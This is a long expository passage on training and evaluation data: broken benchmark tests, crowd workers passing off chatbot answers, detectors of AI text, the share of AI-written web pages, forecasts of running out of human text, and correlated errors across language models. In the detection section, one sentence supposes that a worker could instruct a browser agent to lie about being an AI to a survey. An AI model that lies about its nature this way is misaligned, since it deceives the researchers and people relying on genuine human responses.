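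Yet the best models already passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too easy, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. In nearly 25 per cent, the main fault was an overly strict test or an incomplete or misleading description. If these tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 75 per cent, so the best models must have passed some of them, whether by a lucky guess, by following the project's conventions or from memory.

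OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But its examples from SWE-bench Verified are public, so anyone can compare the descriptions with the tests. Faulty tests can also mislead forecasters. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months, which a forecaster could mistake for a slowdown in programming ability when it was partly due to faults in the tests.

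### Paid answers that came from chatbots

Buyers of human data also risk receiving synthetic data and recording it as human, because the person they paid may have given the task to a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a summarising task on MTurk half a year after ChatGPT's release and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The workers had a motive to do so, since they earn more by working faster. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking them not to use a model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries from models were good but resembled one another. Workers asked not to use models included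 fewer of the essential keywords, so a buyer who checked only quality would have preferred the chatbots' work.

Those figures are now old, and they come from summarising, a task that suits chatbots unusually well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more typical survey in July and August 2025, asking 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy. The share of respondents suspected of using a language model for at least one written answer was under 10 per cent on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and over 80 per cent on MTurk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98 per cent from earlier work, so a high rating did not rule out chatbot use.

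Each of the five groups had only about 50 people, and MTurk had a reputation for poor data before chatbots existed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the large gap between the platforms suggests that no single figure can describe crowd workers in general. The remedies had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use in the Prolific group they had asked to avoid it, but blocking copy and paste on MTurk led to worse data.

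Other estimates that Xu and Malkin review lie between these extremes. In one online survey, 34 per cent of participants said they had used a language model. Another team used text similarity to estimate that AI had written about 30 per cent of the open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys since ChatGPT's release.

None of these figures applies directly to people who label data, or to the doctors, lawyers and programmers who write training examples for much higher pay. Specialists can also save time with a chatbot, but they have more to lose if the buyer finds out. Chatbot use is also harder to observe in labelling, because a worker can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and then click on one without pasting any text.

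How much harm crowd workers do by using chatbots depends on what the buyer wanted. If an editor needs a clear summary of an article, a good one from a chatbot may be enough. But if a researcher wants to know whether people in Ohio mind drones flying over their gardens, a chatbot's answer is useless however well it reads, unless the respondent only used the chatbot to tidy up the wording of her own opinion.

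When workers use chatbots to label data, the main problem is that their answers are no longer independent, as with the eight copied flood reports. If a buyer takes the majority answer of five workers and three of them pass on the same chatbot's answer, that answer becomes the label. Northcutt and colleagues relied on five MTurk workers per picture in 2021, but someone who repeated the study on MTurk today could not assume that the five answers were five people's own judgments.

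### How detection works and where it fails

How a respondent enters an answer is often the most informative evidence. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pasted text, mouse movements, timing and switches between browser tabs. A person who types an answer usually pauses and deletes words. A polished paragraph that appears all at once, just after the respondent returns from another tab, is more suspicious. The suspected answers were also longer and more detailed, and showed distinctive patterns on simple attention checks.

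These signs can wrongly flag someone who pastes in an answer drafted in a word processor and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. They had tried to get one in a pilot study by assigning 88 student volunteers to use a model or not, but the students behaved differently from online workers. The researchers also couldn't distinguish respondents who had a model correct their grammar from those who had it invent their opinions.

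Detection programs that look only at the finished text have other weaknesses. Epoch AI tested three of them on human writing, AI text from a short prompt, and AI text that imitated a particular author. The programs caught nearly all the AI text from short prompts, but The Decoder, a news site, reported that they missed up to one in five of the imitations, and 24 to 29 per cent of those in scientific writing. AI-written survey answers are even harder to detect because they are short.

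A detector can estimate use in a group quite well and still be unfair to individuals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents used a chatbot, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It flags 160 users and 80 people who wrote their own answers. The total of 240 is not far from the true 200. If f is the flagged share, α the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the true share is

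p = (f − α) / (1 − α − β)

which here gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70, or exactly 20 per cent. But a third of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, and no formula can identify them. A buyer who refuses to pay everyone the detector flags will cheat many honest workers, and one who quietly discards their answers will lose real human data.

AI agents that operate a web browser can now fill in a whole survey. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025, so they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. The agents often identified themselves as AI when asked and declined surveys meant for people. Asking respondents whether they are AI is therefore worthwhile, though a worker could probably instruct an agent to lie.

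### When a model disagrees with the key

Models can now find many of the errors that people make. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath exposed far more faults than the experts' own vetting had. Flags also seem to have become more reliable. In 2021, the workers upheld only 51 per cent of the flags on average, whereas the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged 249 of the 286 flagged tasks, or 87 per cent, to be broken. The comparison is loose, since pictures and programs are very different, but one would expect flags to have improved.

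On SWE-bench Pro, the agents missed some faults that the engineers saw. The largest difference was in weak tests, which the agents found in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. Weak tests are easy to overlook because they need not cause a visible failure, so a reviewer has to think of a bad program that would pass. OpenAI sent the engineers only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find any faults it had missed in the other 445.

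More fundamentally, comparing a model's answers with the key can't reveal mistakes they share. In the example with 1,000 questions, the second model repeated 45 of the key's 60 mistakes, so an audit that starts from their disagreements can find at most the other 15. If the model was right about all 15, correcting them raises its score from 965 to 980 and the perfect solver's from 940 to 955. The key is more accurate, but the worse model still leads by 25 points. Auditors can reduce this problem by using several unrelated models and by having people check a random sample of all the questions, including those on which the models and the key agree.

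In the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, people made the final decisions. The engineers auditing SWE-bench Pro formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before they read the model's analysis. This order matters because a fluent explanation can persuade a tired reviewer. The engineers passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further investigation.

But the final human verdict can also be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found that a corrected label could be wrong even when all five workers had agreed on it. Disputes are better settled with evidence that does not depend on who is arguing. An engineer can show that a problem's tests are faulty by writing a program that meets the description but fails them. A mathematician can write out the derivation for others to check. For a blurred photograph of a small animal at dusk, a sixth vote may add little,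 and asking the photographer would be better.

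## How much of the web people still write, and how long their text will last

Buyers of labels or survey answers can ask the workers how they produced them, but developers who take pretraining text from the web usually can't, because there are billions of pages and few have a record of who or what wrote them. Researchers can study this problem using Common Crawl, the archive that probably passed "vegetative electron microscopy" on to language models. It copies a large part of the public web about once a month and keeps the old copies, so researchers can compare the web of 2019 with the web of 2026.

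### About a quarter of pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 of these copies, or crawls, made between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 23.6 per cent of the pages in the latest crawl. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

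People therefore still write most of the web. Their share is larger than the remaining three-quarters, because a page counts as AI text even if its author only had a chatbot revise her draft, as with the walker's page about the mountain path.

The share of pages with AI text varies a great deal across the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the lowest-ranked group. The two lowest-ranked groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

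The estimate also varies by language and type of site. It is 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It is 29.5 per cent for .com addresses, but about 6 per cent for those of American universities (.edu) and government bodies (.gov).

### How the estimate allows for detector errors

Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors. Open Pangram, a free model from the detection company Pangram, was trained on labelled examples to recognise AI text, and it scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, scored only the pages that contained some English.

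Hardly any AI text existed on the web before 2022, so the researchers could treat nearly every flag in the 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 as a false alarm. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. To find out how often the detectors missed AI text, the researchers tested them on collections of text whose origin was known. On one of these, Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the AI text in English but only 36 per cent in other languages.

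Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error with a statistical model that uses the same relation as the calculation for crowd workers. They applied it to each combination of language, page length, type of address and PageRank group, and weighted each by its number of pages in the crawl. As a check on the false alarms, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

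The estimate's weak point is the error rates after 2021, because no later crawl is known to be free of AI text. If a detector flags more pages, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be mistaking more human text for AI text, for instance because people have picked up chatbots' habits. The researchers assumed that the error rates changed once, after 2021, then stayed constant. On that assumption, the estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent when they varied other parts of the model. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate keep changing, it fell to between 9 and 22 per cent. The published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent is therefore much too narrow for anyone who doubts the assumption. Binoculars was also little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector.

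### Why other studies found 10, 35 and 50 per cent

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled random English pages from the same archive. Open Pangram flagged 10 per cent of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that had just entered the Internet Archive and found a similar share by mid-2025. The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps sites rank well in search engines.

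| Study | Pages | Share with AI text | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated pages among these from after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | About 35% | No |
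| Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | About 50%, mainly AI-written | For false alarms only |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether they cover new pages or all pages. A crawl made in 2026 contains many pages that people wrote in 2012, so AI text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of pages published last month.

This cannot explain why Bestvater and colleagues found 10 per cent when Visokay and colleagues found 32.8 per cent for English-only pages, since both counted old and new pages. Correcting the lower figure for detector errors, with false alarms at 1 per cent and misses at 28 per cent, raises it only to about 13 per cent. The choice of pages and text matters more. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and footers and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They calculate that without these steps the same detector would have flagged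 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 per cent, but the whole range is above 10. The two teams also used different cut-off scores, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Figures for new pages depend on knowing when each page appeared. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and these pages are not a random sample. They probably include more news stories and blog posts than shop listings. Graphite counted only dated articles and lists of at least 100 words, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Such pages are probably the easiest to produce in bulk with a chatbot, which may help explain why Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share is the highest.

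The two figures of 35 per cent don't necessarily confirm each other, although Pew Research Center presents them as broadly in line. One covers pages new to the archive around mid-2025, while the other covers everything dated since November 2022. Both also come from detectors made by Pangram, as does Graphite's. If Pangram's models misclassify some kinds of text, all four studies may contain the same error, as the copied flood reports did.

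Graphite's share went from 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release to 48 per cent after two years, and has stayed near half since early 2025. This is far from the 90 per cent that Europol had estimated for 2026, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) recalls. At first sight it also conflicts with the rapid growth that Visokay and colleagues found. But suppose that new pages replace a quarter of the web every year and half of them have AI text. If the share for the whole web is now 24 per cent, it rises by

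0.25 × (50 − 24) = 6.5 points

over the next year, although nothing has changed among new pages. The increase then shrinks each year as the total approaches half. So a steady share of new articles can explain continuing growth on the whole web, but not easily why the growth has nearly doubled. Kinds of page that Graphite left out must be catching up, unless the detectors have become less accurate. Pages that mix English with another language support the first explanation, since their growth went from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year.

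### Whether AI text has made the web less accurate

None of these shares measures reliability. A detector responds to wording, and a contractor who has a chatbot write up his price list may still publish correct prices. Of the four teams, only Dolezal and colleagues checked facts. They had a language model extract up to five factual claims from each page in their sample, and 50 people recruited on Prolific looked for evidence for or against them. The share of refuted claims was not higher in months with more AI text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

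This is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. Each checker handled claims from five pages, so together they covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight for each of the 33 months. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The study also compared months with each other rather than AI pages with human pages. A claim counted as an error only if a checker found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure village would more likely be marked "not enough evidence". The study would probably have detected a large effect on accuracy, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Most of the American adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed that AI text was making errors more common, and this study neither supports nor disproves that belief.

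The evidence on variety is stronger. Dolezal and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each month's pages were, as Johansen and Baumann did for Danish news, and found that pages became more alike in content as the share of AI text rose (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). The average similarity was 0.070 among AI pages, a third higher than the 0.053 among the others. Both values are tiny because two random web pages have almost nothing in common. Since they don't start out nearly alike, as the Danish agency reports did, the recurring patterns in a model's writing are more likely to make them more alike than less. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in style, but they measured it by comparing three-letter sequences, which is a rather crude test.

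AI pages were also more cheerful, with an average positive sentiment score about twice as high as that of other pages. Such a sample will contain fewer honest complaints from which a model can learn how people describe a disappointing holiday or a bad employer, even if every statement in it is true.

### Filters, trusted sites and old pages

The obvious remedy is to run a detector on the pages before training and drop the ones it flags. Of 1,000 English-only pages in the latest crawl, 328 would have AI text. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, Open Pangram would catch about 236 of them and also remove about 30 human pages. Of the 734 pages left, 92 would still have AI text, so filtering would reduce the share from 33 to about 13 per cent while losing few human pages.

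The results are much worse for other pages. Among 1,000 pages that mix English with another language, about 202 have AI text and 798 don't. The filter's false alarm rate on these pages is 28.5 per cent, so it would remove about 227 of the human pages, more than the number of AI pages. On pages with no English, it would miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text. Developers who filter this way could lose much of what people write in smaller languages while keeping most of the AI text. Pangram's commercial detector does better, catching 71 per cent of the non-English test material, but Pangram charges by the word, which would be expensive for a collection of trillions of words.

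Developers can limit AI text without running a detector by choosing which sites to collect from. If they take only .edu and .gov pages, they get about 6 per cent AI text. Search rankings may help too. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that appear in Google Search. But the most linked-to group of sites holds under 3 per cent of the pages, and a collection built only from universities and ministries would leave out the rabbit breeder. She may not write especially well, but she has handled more rabbits than most people who write about them, and her page may be the only place where some of that experience is written down.

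Pages archived before 2022 are the surest source of human writing. The archive's record shows that a page existed when the crawler copied it, whereas a publisher can print any date on a page. Old pages still contain human mistakes, including the microscopy phrase, and a model trained only on them would not know about later events, such as who won the 2024 Olympic marathon. Developers can use the old archive for most of their training data and add carefully chosen recent pages, but the archive gets more out of date every year.

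Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted in The Star, worries about the supply of knowledge that people produce independently of AI models. A rising share of AI text does not by itself mean that this supply is shrinking. If people write 100 pages a month and models add another 100, the human share falls to half and human pages become harder to find, but people are still writing as much as before.

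### When public human text might run out

Epoch AI has made the best-known forecast of when developers will have used all the public text that people have written. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of web pages that search engines index by the average amount of text on a page, and estimated a total of about 510 trillion tokens. They kept only the 10 to 40 per cent they considered good enough for training, then multiplied that by 3 to 5 because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

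They estimated demand by extrapolating the growth of training sets and computing power. They expected the largest training set to match the stock in about 2028, with an 80 per cent chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is efficient for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times as much of this overtraining, the forecast moved to 2027.

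"Running out" here means that the training set can no longer grow at its usual pace, though the existing text can still be used to train the next model.

In the first version of this forecast, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text such as books, news and scientific papers to run out before 2026. They revised it after other researchers showed that well-filtered web pages work about as well as these curated sources, and that repeated training on the same text does little harm at first. Later in 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting images, audio and video as well as text. The upper figure is fifty times the lower one, so the estimate is too uncertain to be much of a forecast.

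At the end of 2026, the forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't tell how close the largest developers are to the limit because most don't publish the size of their training sets. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later, some of them synthetic. If the largest sets kept growing by this factor of 2.4 a year, they would have passed 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026 and would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2027 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029. Two datasets from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't rule out reaching the limit in 2028.

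AI text on the web makes little difference to when training sets will use up the stock of human text. If 24 per cent of the 300 trillion tokens were not human, sets growing at this rate would reach the limit only about four months earlier. Finding more human text would also gain developers little time, since doubling the stock would delay the date by only nine or ten months.

### Repeated passes, private text and video

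Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth by training models of up to 9 billion parameters on the same text again and again. They fitted the formula

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as good as fresh material. Forty passes are worth about 15 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

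Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of 3 to 5 for repetition. If the formula holds for much larger models, going from four passes to the maximum would stretch the stock by another factor of about four, enough for roughly a year and a half at the growth rate above, but the last passes would take a lot of computing and add very little. Better training methods may do more. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) combined repetition with stronger safeguards against memorising and with averaging over several models, and got the same result with about a fifth of the text. But they used only 200 million tokens, so it is too early to count on this at the scale of the web. Developers can also stretch the stock by having models rewrite existing pages.

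Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the internet, including private text, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, six times as many as the indexed web. Much of this text is in messages and emails that companies cannot use without breaking the law or their users' trust. A model trained on them might repeat someone's medical history to a stranger. Printed books are easier to obtain. Court documents from 2025 show that Anthropic bought millions of them, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

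Some of the public web is closing to crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In a single year, new restrictions put about 5 per cent of C4's text off limits, and 28 per cent of its most actively maintained sources. Villalobos and colleagues' count of existing text therefore includes some that developers may not use.

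Transcribing recorded speech adds relatively little text. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours contain 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training set. Video images are a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from a token of video. Video does record things that nobody has written about. In the flooded town, a camera left running by the mill would have shown how deep the water was there.

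## Forecasts by people and by language models, and the worth of independent errors

The value of an extra source depends on its accuracy and on whether it repeats the mistakes of the sources we already have. A camera by the mill, for example, would be useful even if ten people had already reported from the market square, because none of them could have influenced it. Forecasting is a good field for measuring this because, once the outcome is known, we can see who was wrong, by how much and in which direction.

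### Five onlookers and five models

Suppose 10,000 people gather for a demonstration in a city square. Five onlookers at different windows estimate the size of the crowd without talking to each other. Now suppose instead that nobody watched except one reporter, who wrote 15,000. Other websites repeated her figure, five language models learned from those pages, and all five models answer 15,000. The two histories look like this:

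crowd → five onlookers → five estimates

crowd → one reporter → web pages → five models → five answers

Two reports are causally independent, given the fact they report, if neither influenced the other and no shared source shaped both. The onlookers' estimates meet this definition, but the models' answers don't, because a shared source shaped them, even if five different companies built the models and no model saw another's output. Circular reporting has the same fault, except that here the final reports come from models. The definition includes "given the fact" because good reports all depend on the real size of the crowd and ought to agree for that reason, so only agreement on a wrong figure suggests a common source.

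If all five onlookers had published their estimates, a model could have learned from all of them, and its answer might have been better than most of theirs. But a second model trained on the same five estimates would add little, because it would have no new observations to learn from.

Causally independent reports can still have related errors. If the same row of trees hides part of the square from every window, all five onlookers will guess too low. Measuring how closely errors agree is therefore useful, as well as tracing where the reports came from.

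### How many independent sources a group is worth

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantities, and each source's errors average zero over many questions. Suppose also that all the sources have the same error variance σ² (the average squared error) and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all the sources make the same error on every question.

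The variance of the average error adds up n terms for the sources themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do as well as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of sources. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

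| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.29 |
| Any number | No limit | 5 | 1.30 |

If each onlooker's estimate is typically wrong by 1,000 people, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically wrong by 100. If the onlookers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically wrong by about 460. With a correlation of 0.77, it is wrong by about 880, which is hardly better than one onlooker's estimate.

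Assuming that all pairs of sources are equally correlated is not very restrictive. If some pairs are more alike than others, the average correlation across pairs can be used instead, and the result for a plain average is the same. Unequal accuracy matters more, because a plain average then gives the least accurate sources too much weight.

The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If the trees make everyone guess 2,000 too low, the average of a million onlookers' guesses is still 2,000 too low. With a shared bias b, the mean squared error of the average is b² + σ²/m, and more sources reduce only the second term.

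Votes on yes-or-no questions have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe each model's chance of error with a hidden score that is partly common to all models. If each model is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then the error rate of an unlimited number of models falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

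where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, even infinitely many models are wrong on about 12 per cent of questions.

### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how correlated the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events. The questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read the question and some background, then gave a probability. The error is this probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

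The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the other two pairs of models were close to 0.75, and the average was 0.77. Three models with that average correlation are equivalent to 1.18 independent sources. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the limit for any number of models. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they share.

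Some of the questions were older than the models, which may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with near certainty. The average correlation was almost the same, at 0.78.

A more serious problem is that measuring errors this way produces a high correlation even between faultless forecasters. Suppose two people each give ten events a 70 per cent chance, the best possible forecast, and seven happen. Both people have an error of −0.3 on those seven events and +0.7 on the other three, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. This correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, which neither person could have predicted by thinking more independently.

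Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The models' Brier scores (average squared errors, so lower is better) were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084. If the users' whole score were luck, luck would account for about half the variance of the models' errors, and the correlation between the remaining, avoidable errors would be about 0.5. The actual correlation between avoidable errors is therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77. Even at 0.5, three models are worth only one and a half independent ones.

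The comparison with people is weaker because Spiro did not measure how closely individual people's errors correlate on these 568 questions. The study used only the users' combined forecast. Spiro takes the typical range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, from a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes and colleagues, and concludes that the models' correlation is three to five times higher. But two well-informed people answering the same questions would also miss in the same direction when an outcome was unexpected, so their errors could easily correlate above 0.3. People plausibly err more independently than these models did, but this study doesn't establish by how much.

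### Whether models' errors reach human forecasters

In a second study, Spiro tested whether people had begun to adopt the models' mistakes. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the users' combined forecast from before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the models' answer.

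The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But forecasts usually improve as news comes in, and the models' answers were closer to the truth than chance, so the forecasts could have moved towards those answers just by moving towards the real outcome. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

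This is very weak evidence that people are unaffected. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to have a good chance. Its second measurement came only two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have relied on it much and the models whose answers Spiro used did not yet exist.

A third study compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users and the models tended to overestimate the chance of events on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both were about 25 percentage points too high. Spiro suggests that the models learned these habits from human writing, which is plausible because people wrote most of their training text. But the comparison covered only five topics, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. If several widely expected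 products happened to be late, even sensible forecasts would look too optimistic.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems because each question has a fixed answer and several wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice.

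Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models may not be more varied. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement, though. If a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a strong model marked wrong on 100 questions may have been right on half of them. Another strong model would agree with it on those 50 because both would give the correct answer.

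Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Each of 20 companies ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the companies had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Many of them may have been unsuited to the job, so the gap does not measure unfairness. But applicants whom one model had wrongly rejected were less likely to find a company that disagreed.

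A test of Colombian law shows how shared errors affect a vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

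A majority vote of the 15 models beat 11 of them, and its accuracy was nearly ten percentage points above their average of 74.6 per cent. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote would have been a good choice for somebody who didn't know which model was best. It lost to the best model partly because it gave weaker models the same weight as stronger ones.

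They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. But with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time, so the figure is almost no evidence of hidden knowledge.

Some of the shared failures were due to flaws in the questions. A few questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Human candidates would have shared these failures too.

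### Asking one model thirty times

An easy way to get many answers is to ask one model repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much this helps on Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity nobody is likely to have measured, such as how much coffee is drunk at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models and measured errors in powers of ten.

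Depending on the model, between 30 and 63 per cent of single answers were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent. The reduction would have been between 74 and 79 per cent if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

This happens because each model has its own usual answer to each problem. Suppose people drank 2,000 litres of coffee at the conference and a model's usual estimate is around 20,000. Its thirty answers will scatter around 20,000, so averaging them reduces the scatter but leaves the error of about 18,000 litres. Across all the problems, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. The answers look independent on any one problem because their scatter around the model's usual answer is random.

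Using different models helped a little. The correlation between single answers from two models was 0.59, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be worth about 1.7 independent answers. Groups of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than groups that each used only one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a group made up only of the most accurate model.

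All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if drawn towards about a million. People's estimates similarly drift towards the middle of a range. Combining models did not reduce their shared average bias. When the models read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93 per cent, but the error common to the team hardly changed.

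The models were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and could not reason at length before answering. Larger models that look things up might behave differently. The cause of the shared errors is also unclear, since both similar training text and problems that mislead everyone would produce them.

### Twelve hundred metaphors for time

Many requests have no right answer, so there is no error to correlate, but researchers can still measure how much the answers differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared the answers with embeddings, like those used on the Danish news articles.

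Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The 25 models produced 1,250 answers when asked for a metaphor about time, and most were versions of "time is a river". A smaller group described time as a weaver. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both began a sentence with "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

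The study didn't collect people's answers to the same requests, and some people would certainly also have written that time is a river. Two answers to the same request should also be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made a better comparison in a separate study, which Kim and colleagues cite. They gave creative tasks to both people and models and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. Models also give a narrow range of answers when they simulate people's opinions in surveys.

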